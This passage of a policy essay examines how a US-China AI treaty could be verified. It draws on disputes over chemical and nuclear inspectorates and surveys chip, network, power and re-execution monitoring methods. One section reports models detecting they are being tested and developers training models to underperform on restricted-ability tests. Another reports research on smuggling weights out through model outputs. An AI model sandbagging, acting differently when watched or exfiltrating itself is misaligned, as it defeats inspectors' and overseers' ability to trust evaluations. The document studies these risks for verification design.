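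The trouble began during Syria's civil war. OPCW fact-finders could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. From 2015 a joint UN-OPCW body identified the users, usually Syrian government forces, according to the disarmament blog The Trench. Russia, Syria's ally, had voted to create the joint body but vetoed an extension of its mandate in November 2017, after it blamed Syria for an attack with the nerve agent sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

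Britain and 30 other countries then proposed that the OPCW name the culprits itself. At a special session in June 2018, members defeated five amendments and adopted the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. That was 77 per cent of the votes cast, above the two-thirds needed. China, Russia, Iran and Syria were among the countries that voted against. Consensus had broken down so badly that members even had to vote on the agenda (OPCW, 2018).

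Kalamanov, the head of the Russian delegation, expressed "categorical disagreement" in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018) and warned against politicising and dividing the organisation. Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that only the Security Council could legitimately create a body to assign blame. The majority acknowledged in the OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), that the Council had primary responsibility for international peace, but did not accept that this gave it the only say.

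Russia had a reasonable legal point. The treaty does not plainly authorise the OPCW to name culprits, and member states were now subject to powers that did not exist when they joined. But the treaty's rules for investigating an alleged attack already let inspectors report information that might identify where a weapon came from. The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, also wanted the new power. He argued, in remarks quoted in the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, that wilful defiance of the ban should not go unchallenged. The main weakness of Russia's position was practical, because any new body would have needed approval from the Council, where Russia had used its veto to close the previous one.

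In November 2018, China went further than its June vote and joined Russia in proposing an open-ended group of states to examine how the new powers would work. Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding* reports that members rejected the proposal by 82 to 30. The minority had gained six votes since June, while the majority had not grown. Members also approved a budget to pay for the powers, in the OPCW's first ever budget vote, which was held because Russia and Iran insisted on it.

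Syria refused to deal with the OPCW's new investigators, so they had to rely on samples, witnesses and images. In 2020 they reported that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in 2017. Two former OPCW inspectors also accused managers of ignoring doubts about a chlorine attack at Douma in 2018. An internal inquiry concluded that the two had lacked access to much of the evidence. The dispute leaves some doubt about Douma but gives little support to Syria's general denials. After the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, and the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with chemical weapons.

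The United States has also put pressure on the OPCW. In 2002 it led a campaign to remove the first director-general, the Brazilian José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani believed the United States wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have led to inspections that could have weakened the case for war. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful and a threat to the independence of international officials. The head of an AI verifier would need better protection, such as a single long term and removal only for proven misconduct.

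### The nuclear inspectors and Iran

Iran is one of the states that must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel's prime minister publicly identified another site, at Turquzabad, as a secret store. IAEA inspectors took samples there the following year and found particles of processed uranium. Israeli intelligence had in effect told the inspectors where to look, but the evidence that Iran had something to explain came from their own samples.

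Iran never explained the undeclared nuclear material at several sites in a way that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found credible. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board adopted a resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), which found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over the material. The board noted the agency's conclusion that the sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, and found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted nothing to weapons. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN News, 2025). China and Russia voted against the resolution.

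Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. In early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The law banned new cameras, visits by inspectors and reports to the agency, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*. Inspectors could return only with the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, and their return would also depend on the safety of nuclear sites (Iran Daily's *Pezeshkian enacts law suspending cooperation with IAEA* gives the Iranian account). Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the deal after another critical resolution in November, according to Davenport (2025) in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

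A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the IAEA's board passed a resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), stating that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's declared uranium for a year. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. On 9 September the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 23 members voted in favour, 8 abstained, and only China, Russia and Niger voted against.

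The four Western sponsors say that the board was patient. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they list five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 at which the board could have reported Iran to the Council but did not. According to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*, China and Russia joined Iran in denying that the agency had a legal basis even for its reports on Iranian activities, and said that it risked politicising a technical matter.

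In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), argues that a finding of non-compliance requires evidence of a breach, and that the agency has never reported the diversion of any nuclear material. He adds that in 2015 the board closed the file on Iran's past activities. On access, he says that Iran has not suspended its obligations but cannot perform them while under attack, and points out that the agency itself withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

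The board found Iran in breach for failing to declare material and answer questions, which the argument about diversion does not address. A state that refuses to answer questions can make diversion impossible to prove. The file closed in 2015 also could not cover samples that inspectors took in 2019. Najafi's argument about the danger to inspectors during a war is stronger. But the claim that Iran never suspended cooperation is hard to accept, because Iran had passed a law suspending it.

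Other Iranian officials have made graver charges. ABC Color's *Irán acusa al director del OIEA de complicidad* (2026) reports that after the September vote, the foreign ministry's spokesman accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of making it part of a process that led from technical reports to political justification and then to war. In November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to Iran's enemies, according to Anadolu Agency's *İran*. Officials have also claimed that the agency revealed the identities of scientists whom Israel later killed. Grossi denies this, according to Orinoco Tribune's *Iran to IAEA Chief*, which takes Iran's side.

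Iran has published no conclusive proof of leaks from the IAEA. Israel has penetrated Iran's government and nuclear programme deeply enough to steal an archive, so it had little need of the IAEA to identify the scientists. The timing of the attacks is better evidence of a different problem, which is that attackers could use the agency's resolutions and statements as a justification. Israel attacked a day after the resolution of June 2025, and Mint reports that the war of 2026 began a day after the agency described renewed activity near the bombed sites. Rumours of an Israeli attack were already circulating before the June vote, so the resolution probably did not cause the war.

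Iran now also has a military reason to refuse access. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November 2026 that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the request for inspections was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Even honest inspectors could reveal this. If they reported that a hall had survived, Washington would know what to bomb next, which is the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe.

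*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors saw only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November meeting. They have been unable to locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency has asked for "incremental steps" towards inspections. The bombing of declared sites has therefore left the world knowing less about Iran's uranium than it did during the earlier disputes between Iran and the inspectors.

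Grossi also stood for UN secretary-general while he was handling the dispute. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate for that post, so he needed both the United States and China not to block him. There is no sign that his candidacy changed any report, but a treaty for an AI verifier could remove such suspicion by barring the verifier's head from seeking another international office for some years.

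### China and the water from Fukushima

China has itself rejected an IAEA finding, in a case that did not involve weapons. Japan had stored large amounts of contaminated water at the Fukushima nuclear plant, where reactors melted down in 2011, and planned to filter it, dilute it and pump it into the sea. Filtering removes most radioactive substances but leaves tritium, a form of hydrogen that is hard to separate from water. Japan asked the IAEA to review the plan. The agency formed a task force with experts from eleven countries, including China, and reported in July 2023 that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment.

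Beijing called the report hasty and said it did not fully reflect the views of the experts who took part. The Chinese member of the task force complained that the experts had limited influence on the report. China also objected that Japan had asked the agency to review only the discharge into the sea, not the alternatives, and that much of the data came from samples supplied by the Japanese operator. Japan began releasing the water on 24 August, and China banned all Japanese seafood the same day.

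Some of these objections were reasonable. A government that chooses the question and supplies the samples has a good deal of influence over an inspection, whoever writes the report. The objection to the science was much weaker. Japan dilutes the water until it contains less than 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre, while the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water is 10,000. Chinese nuclear plants also release tritium, and Qinshan's annual discharge has been several times Fukushima's limit. China answered, correctly, that water from normal reactors had never touched melted fuel, but this difference matters only if the filters fail, which anyone could check by sampling the water.

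The dispute eased after China was allowed to take its own samples. A Chinese scientist had joined an IAEA sampling trip in October 2023, but China wanted more than a place on the agency's team. In September 2024 it agreed with Japan that China and other interested countries could take their own samples under IAEA supervision and analyse them in their own laboratories. Chinese experts collected seawater near the plant that October. In January 2025 China's atomic energy authority announced that it had found nothing abnormal, and in June China reopened its market to seafood from all but ten of Japan's 47 prefectures.

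The arrangement gave China the ability it had lacked to take and test its own samples, for years, without relying on Japan or the IAEA. The water and the agency's measurements had not changed, but Beijing could now tell its own public that Chinese scientists had checked. Argentina trusts inspections in Brazil in a similar way. This suggests that Beijing would value a seat on an AI laboratory's expert panel much less than the right to run Chinese tests on the same model.

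Politics still affected the dispute. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. Within two weeks China had stopped seafood imports again. It told Japan that the water needed further monitoring, though nobody had reported a change in it. China also said that Japan had not supplied promised technical documents, and Chinese officials linked the trade to Takaichi's remarks.

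Samples were also easy to share at Fukushima, because a bottle of seawater can be divided between several laboratories and, unlike a copy of an AI model, contains no secrets.

### Why trust broke down

The table compares the main complaint in each case with the evidence for it. It treats the two inspectorates in Iraq, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, separately because the complaints against them came from opposite sides. The third and fourth columns contain judgements.

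| Inspectorate | Main complaint | How well supported | What the accuser stood to gain | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean commission | Polish and Czechoslovak members protected the North | Well | Freedom to bring in new weapons | Ended in 1956 |
| UNSCOM | Inspections served American intelligence | Well, in large part | An end to inspection | None after December 1998 |
| UNMOVIC | Inspectors could not show that Iraq had disarmed | Poorly | A case for invasion | Ended by war in 2003 |
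| OPCW | A majority gave it powers beyond the treaty | Arguable in law | Protection for Syria | Investigators shut out until Assad fell |
| IAEA in Iran | Leaks, and reports that led to war | Leaks unproven; the timing is a matter of record | Secrecy about its uranium | Bushehr only, by late 2026 |
| IAEA at Fukushima | Japan controlled the question and the samples | Partly | Pressure on Japan | Widened in 2024 |

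Leaks are the best-proven kind of partiality and the easiest to address in advance by treaty, which can bar the verifier from giving information back to intelligence services and let both sides examine its equipment. A promise from the director would not be enough, because UNSCOM's leaders may not have known about the worst of the American spying. For the same reason, China would probably insist on inspecting any American device before it entered a Chinese data centre, and the United States would want the same right.

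Staffing gets more attention than it deserves. The inspection commission in Korea had equal numbers of nominees from each side and achieved very little, while UNMOVIC had independent professionals and reached a largely correct conclusion that the United States did not believe. A balanced staff may be necessary for both governments to sign a treaty, but it does not settle what they should do when their nominees disagree or when a government's own intelligence agencies contradict the inspectors.

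The power to assign blame is harder to design. An inspectorate that can confirm an attack but not say who was responsible is of limited use to the victim, which is why Britain's proposal won so much support. But China voted against giving the OPCW that power, and later against using the IAEA's findings to refer Iran to the Security Council. Both times it was outvoted by a majority that included the United States. China's record is consistent with accepting technical inspection but rejecting verdicts it cannot block. An AI verifier could publish measurements, such as the number of chips at a site or the size of a training run, and leave each government to decide whether they amounted to a violation. For this to work, the treaty would have to define its limits exactly, because a vague limit would revive the dispute over blame.

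Of the causes of these accusations, the use of force is the one a verifier can do least about. Bombing began within about a day of an inspection report or resolution in December 1998, June 2025 and February 2026. The attacking governments had prepared beforehand and had their own reasons, so the inspectors were hardly responsible, but a state that expects the same treatment will see every report as a danger. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an open attack on a data centre is much less likely than the attacks on Iran were. Sabotage or a sudden ban on chip exports would be more plausible. The two governments could agree not to retaliate after an adverse finding until a fixed period for repeat measurements and talks had passed. Either could break that promise, but it would then have to explain why it had not waited.

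How a state that alleges bias reacts to a remedy helps show whether its grievance was real. China asked for its own samples at Fukushima, got them and relaxed its ban on Japanese seafood for a time, so some of its distrust was probably sincere. Iraq got an inspectorate with independent staff but still refused to admit it until an invasion was close. Russia's preferred remedy for its complaints about the OPCW was a decision by a body in which it had a veto. An AI treaty could apply this test by requiring any government that alleges bias to name a correction it would accept, and by continuing inspections while the verifier makes that correction.

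## Technical methods that require less trust in the verifier

Governments need to trust a verifier less if they can each check its instruments. China relaxed its ban on Japanese seafood after Chinese scientists tested the water themselves, and some researchers want to make a similar check possible in data centres. They are designing equipment whose results the United States and China could both accept without trusting the inspectors or each other. Nearly all of this equipment has so far only been designed, simulated or tried on a small number of chips.

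### One device, two suspicious governments

Suppose American inspectors put a sensor in a Chinese data centre. China has to be sure the sensor does not also record model weights or send signals back to the United States, and the United States has to be sure nobody has altered it to falsely report compliance. If either government supplies the sensor, it settles its own doubt but makes the other's worse. An inspectorate could supply it instead, but both governments would then have to trust the inspectorate.

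Inspectors of nuclear warheads face the same problem. They can identify a warhead by its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal design secrets. Specialists therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The detector takes the full measurement, a simple computer compares it with an agreed standard, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system for plutonium from dismantled weapons, but never put it into service. Britain and Norway later built a barrier together, using simple parts that both countries' scientists could examine.

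The host could still have doctored the computer behind the light. One solution is for the host to supply several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle. The copy that measured the warhead stays behind, because it might have stored secret information. If the host had doctored five copies out of ten and the inspectors took five away, the chance that they would find nothing wrong is 1 in 252. If the host had doctored only one, the chance that the inspectors would use it for the measurement is one in ten, so a host that had to cheat repeatedly would be unlikely to succeed every time.

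Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives a simpler example in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. An X-ray machine called CargoScan, installed at a Soviet missile factory, let the Americans check an important fact, the diameter of missiles leaving by rail, without revealing other sensitive parts of the design. Fist overstates its role when he credits it with making the 1987 missile treaty possible, since it began operating only in 1990.

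AI inspectors need more than a diameter. They may have to establish what hundreds of thousands of chips did over several months.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly from RAND that Brundage co-wrote, sets out the fullest plan. It draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts, and divides verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it obeyed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are any undeclared data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would do so in whichever way its rival was worst at detecting. If an inspectorate had a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheat would use a hidden data centre and be caught only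 about 30 per cent of the time.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle answer all four questions. They think the layers that rely on people could be ready with little preparation, but states could probably evade the technical ones until research is much further along.

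The table lists the main methods. The figures in its last column are estimates that Scher and Thiergart made in November 2024.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Who must trust whom | Readiness in late 2026 | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Number and location of declared chips | The host trusts visitors to look at nothing else | Feasible now | Under 1 year |
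| Locating chips by signal | Rough position | Inspectors trust the chip's secret key | Proposal | 2–4 years |
| Records made inside chips | Which programs ran | Both trust the chip's designer and manufacturer | Limited versions on sale | 3–5 years for a secure version |
| Network taps | Fingerprints of data, for later checks | Each side trusts the parts it controls | Design, with a pilot under way | Under 2 years for a related add-on processor |
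| Re-running sampled work | Whether a declaration is true | Both trust a shared secure facility | Tests on small models, with a pilot under way | No figure |
| Power meters | Whether chips are probably training a model | Inspectors trust the meter, and the host trusts it to record nothing else | Tests on single chips and simulations | No figure |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Staff trust inspectors to protect them | Common in other fields | Little preparation |
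| National intelligence | Whatever a state can find | Each state trusts its own agencies | In use | None |

### Counting and locating chips

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. They would then periodically check the identities of a random sample of chips, with cameras running between visits. The scheme is weakest for the millions of chips already in use, because nobody has tracked them centrally.

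*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where chips are, who has them and what users do with them. The methods it considers could be ready in about a year, and accredited outside auditors could be among those carrying them out. Avellar and Grunewald wrote mainly for officials who enforce American export controls, but they say the methods could also help to monitor an international agreement. Beijing would, however, have reason to distrust a system that Washington had first used against it.

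A chip could also prove roughly where it is without a visit. A server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little because networks cause delays, so the method needs servers in many places. The method would reveal only the chip's general location, which should be acceptable to the host. But the result is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect a key from a determined government.

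### Security features inside the chip

AI chips already contain features that could reveal much more. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing, which hides data from both sides, can sign the results of an agreed program. Together they could produce a signed record of every job a chip had done. Britain's AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted confidential computing for AI safety tests.

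Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told the Center for Humane Technology that people using today's chips can often prove that they ran a particular computation. A treaty requires proof that the chips ran nothing else, which is much harder to get from hardware that the inspected state controls.

The security record is also poor. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

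At least at first, Scher and Thiergart preferred to put a small secure processor beside each existing chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Two years later, the field has pilots but no finished device. Lack of money is a likely reason. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for this kind of hardware in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected for a wider group of chip-based methods in 2025.

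### Monitoring the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a gateway that contains no processor both sides must trust. The gateway would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It first standardises the traffic's timing and labelling, which could otherwise carry hidden messages. It then computes hashes of the contents, short fingerprints that would change if the data changed, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching data for examination in a secure facility.

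Each side checks the parts it does not control. The inspectors rely on the processor that makes the hashes, while the host uses a passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, to get its own copy of everything sent to them. The host can therefore confirm that nothing but hashes has left. When the gateway needs a random number, each side's machine commits to a number, a and b, before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them:

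r = a XOR b.

XOR compares the two numbers bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If either number is truly random, the result is too, so neither government has to trust the other's machine.

Random checks can expose small lies. If a fraction p of the host's records is false, k checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance.

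Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have not yet tested the whole design. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They point to existing equipment that works at such speeds. The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, but it does not prevent the work itself, and inspectors must be sure that the results have no other way out.

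### Re-running a sample of the work

Somebody has to handle the host's code and model weights to check what was hashed. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a facility that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and protect the computers so that it could trust the results. The host would control outside communications so that little more than a verdict could leave. The computers would repeat random segments of a training run, or of the model's ordinary use, and compare the results with the declaration.

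Rerunning a model rarely reproduces its results exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. *DiFR* (2025) tests whether the differences are harmless noise or a sign that the operator ran something other than the declared model. The verifier puts each recorded question and answer through the declared model, with the same settings and random seed, and scores the difference. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applied this type of score to four open models to see whether someone could smuggle out a model's weights in its answers. On the largest, with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers could carry smuggled data without detection, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. In the paper's example, the time needed to smuggle out a one-terabyte model rose from about one day to more than 200 days.

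However, when Cankaya and colleagues apply the same leak rate to a large data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, they find that a model of that size could leak out in under three days. Better methods of reproducing results exactly could prevent most of this leakage. The checks also detect ordinary software faults, which helps the operator but gives inspectors more alarms to explain.

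Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing has fitted out racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team that tries to defeat the monitoring equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. These are the developers' own descriptions, but the team's control over the test plan is a good sign.

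### Measuring electricity

A power meter reveals far less than a copy of the code. When chips train a large model, they repeat a cycle about once a second, drawing more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. Inference, or running a finished model, has no such steady rhythm.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power supply of a single H200 and collected 930 five-second recordings from 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. A further 680 recordings contained training disguised as inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) adds recordings of a declared service with periods of training hidden in it.

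Inspectors would rarely get a sensor onto every chip, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter for a whole facility could detect. In simulations, the meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and it needed only two readings a second. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, however, the meter detected at least 87 per cent of disguised runs, with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate. In small-scale training, this disguise increased the compute needed by 93 to 267 per cent, so a violator would have to hide about two to four times as much computation.

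These results come from a model of a data centre, and real data centres may be messier. Any other job with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per site per day, 60 sites would produce about 22 false alarms a year.

Chips also report data such as their own power use and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) collected this data from 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, and 59 other jobs. Kimpson and colleagues cite an accuracy of 98.2 per cent for this kind of data, falling to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised cases. The method adds almost no overhead, but it relies on chips that the inspected state controls.

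Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder limit that may be available sooner. Inspectors would require the chips to be divided into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could run models that answer text questions, but they could not exchange enough data to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. The limit might also prevent legitimate work with images or video, and new training methods could make it obsolete.

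### People and intelligence agencies

Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people know about them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 accomplices independently had a 1 per cent chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

With 30 accomplices, the chance that at least one reports the violation falls to 26 per cent. A government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chance would be lower, and it will fall further if AI takes over more of the research. Baker and colleagues propose anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular meetings between staff and inspectors. These measures would help little unless employees believed that inspectors could protect them from their own government.

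Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. Satellites and other remote monitoring tools, which arms-control treaties call national technical means, can help find large buildings and power lines, but they probably cannot distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Agencies can also use informants and intercepted messages. Baker and colleagues argue that a third country could rely on the United States and China to catch each other's violations, because each would want to. Intelligence is better at finding violations than at showing that a state has complied. A state can also keep the sources of an accusation secret, so others may have no way to check it, as the dispute over Iraq's weapons showed.

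### Models that behave differently in tests

An agreement might limit what models can do as well as how much compute they use. Secure hardware could then prove that inspectors had tested the same model that the public or the army was using, but not that the model had behaved normally during the test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes produced text saying that it was probably being tested. A developer might also deliberately train a model to do badly on tests of the abilities that the agreement restricts. In either case, the signed test result would be misleading even though it came from the right model.

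Inspectors could make tests look more like ordinary use by drawing them from real requests, but those contain users' private information. They could also train a copy of the model further to bring out hidden abilities, which requires the weights and a secure place to use them. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the testing and invent new tests themselves. Such a system's memory could be erased afterwards, unlike a human inspector's. But both governments would first have to trust the AI system, which is a harder version of the original problem of trusting the verifier. For now, a limit on compute would depend much less on such tests than a limit on abilities would.

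### Decisions that equipment cannot make

Equipment might confirm that a training run used fewer than a certain number of operations, but someone has to choose that number, and staying under it does not show that the resulting model is safe. The right limit also changes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the world's stock of compute keeps growing during a pause in AI development, so a secret project can catch up with the paused frontier sooner. If compute went on doubling every nine months, there would be eight times as much after 27 months, and a state that hid the same share of it could finish in 30 days a run that would once have taken 240. The parties would have to tighten the limits or speed up detection, and a treaty that needed a new agreement for each change would probably fall behind.

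In some designs a chip works only while it has a valid licence signed with a secret key, so whoever holds the key can switch off a country's AI. If every licence needed both American and Chinese signatures, either government could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign, but if a shutdown needed both signatures, a violator could block it. A third party with the deciding vote would have to be extremely trustworthy. Baker and colleagues also describe a milder system in which the inspected state signs its own licences and the verifier can see them but not refuse them. This system could not stop a violation, but both governments seem much more likely to accept it.

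The two governments could pick sites for routine inspections with the same kind of joint random number that the gateway uses. No one would have to decide which sites to visit, so nobody could complain about the choice. But an inspection based on suspicion requires someone to judge whether the evidence justifies it, and that evidence may come from a spy.

Ambiguous results will be the most common source of trouble. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then moving to a closer investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. A treaty could make the early steps automatic, for example by requiring the host to let inspectors re-run the work within two days of an alarm, but shutting down a large data centre is too costly to be automatic. Baker and colleagues also note that governments may find it easier to believe that a third-party verifier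 is acting in good faith than that a rival is, but that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence capabilities.

### A laboratory that makes the tools

A joint laboratory is better suited to developing and certifying this equipment than to using it to judge governments. Baker and colleagues want monitoring devices to be simple, open to examination and identical for both countries, and suggest that the parties might develop them together. CERN's rule that members publish their results suits the design of a power meter, though it would be dangerous for a frontier model. The laboratory could work on old chips, without the best models or a right to enter anyone's data centres. Similarly, American and Soviet scientists tested their instruments together in 1988 before relying on them under a treaty.

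The laboratory would certify devices, so it would not have to accuse anyone. A certificate for a meter might state how often it fails to detect training, how often it raises a false alarm and exactly what data it sends. Each government could take random copies of the meter home and repeat the tests. The laboratory would need both American and Chinese chips, since a meter that worked well on one might fail on the other, and the US government would have to permit the export of the American ones.

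The laboratory could also bring Chinese researchers into this work. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley, California, where about 40 people discussed a system that would not require trusting either side's chips. The participants concluded that the field was still tiny and that mainland China had essentially no researchers working on AI verification for treaties. If that continues, Beijing will eventually have to accept or reject a finished American system. Chinese engineers who had helped choose the design and tried to break it could give their government a much better reason to accept it.

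Even with joint staffing, certification can miss flaws, because the people best able to break these devices work for intelligence agencies, which may prefer to exploit a flaw rather than report it. The laboratory would therefore have to retest its devices regularly, and the treaty should never depend on only one of them. A government that did not want to be inspected could also keep finding faults so that no device ever passed. To remove that incentive, the treaty could provide for human inspections until a certified device was ready.

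## What the two governments have said and done

This equipment is useless unless the United States and China allow it into their data centres, and they are far from agreeing to that. Between 2024 and 2026 they agreed to discuss AI, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They set no verifiable limits on AI. Neither government appears to have publicly endorsed a third-party verifier, although both have indicated some of what they would object to in one.

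### The talks up to September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco the previous November. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about limits on chip exports. China's team came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, rather than from the agencies that usually negotiate technical rules for AI. The two sides held no second round while Biden was president.

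In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by doing so, since neither country had announced plans to hand the decision to a machine. Nobody could check the commitment without examining the systems each country would use to fight a nuclear war, which are among the systems they would be least willing to open to inspectors. But both governments did put the commitment in writing, which they have not done with some later ones.

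A few months earlier, in July 2024, China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI inspectorate could lose its access for the same reason, even if nobody objected to its work.

The AI talks resumed under Donald Trump. After he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to stop non-state actors from obtaining powerful models, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed an agreement to hold a dialogue but did not mention a protocol.

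Bessent expected the first meeting within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026), but it did not take place until September. Quartz also reported that China wanted technical rather than political talks, but Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. The same article reports that the two countries are preparing the next round as part of their trade consultations.

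Trade negotiators are useful for AI talks because they meet often and can offer each other concessions. But using them also makes AI part of the same bargain as tariffs and rare earths. If the two countries set up a verifier this way, either might threaten to suspend inspections during a dispute about something else.

### Two accounts of the September summit

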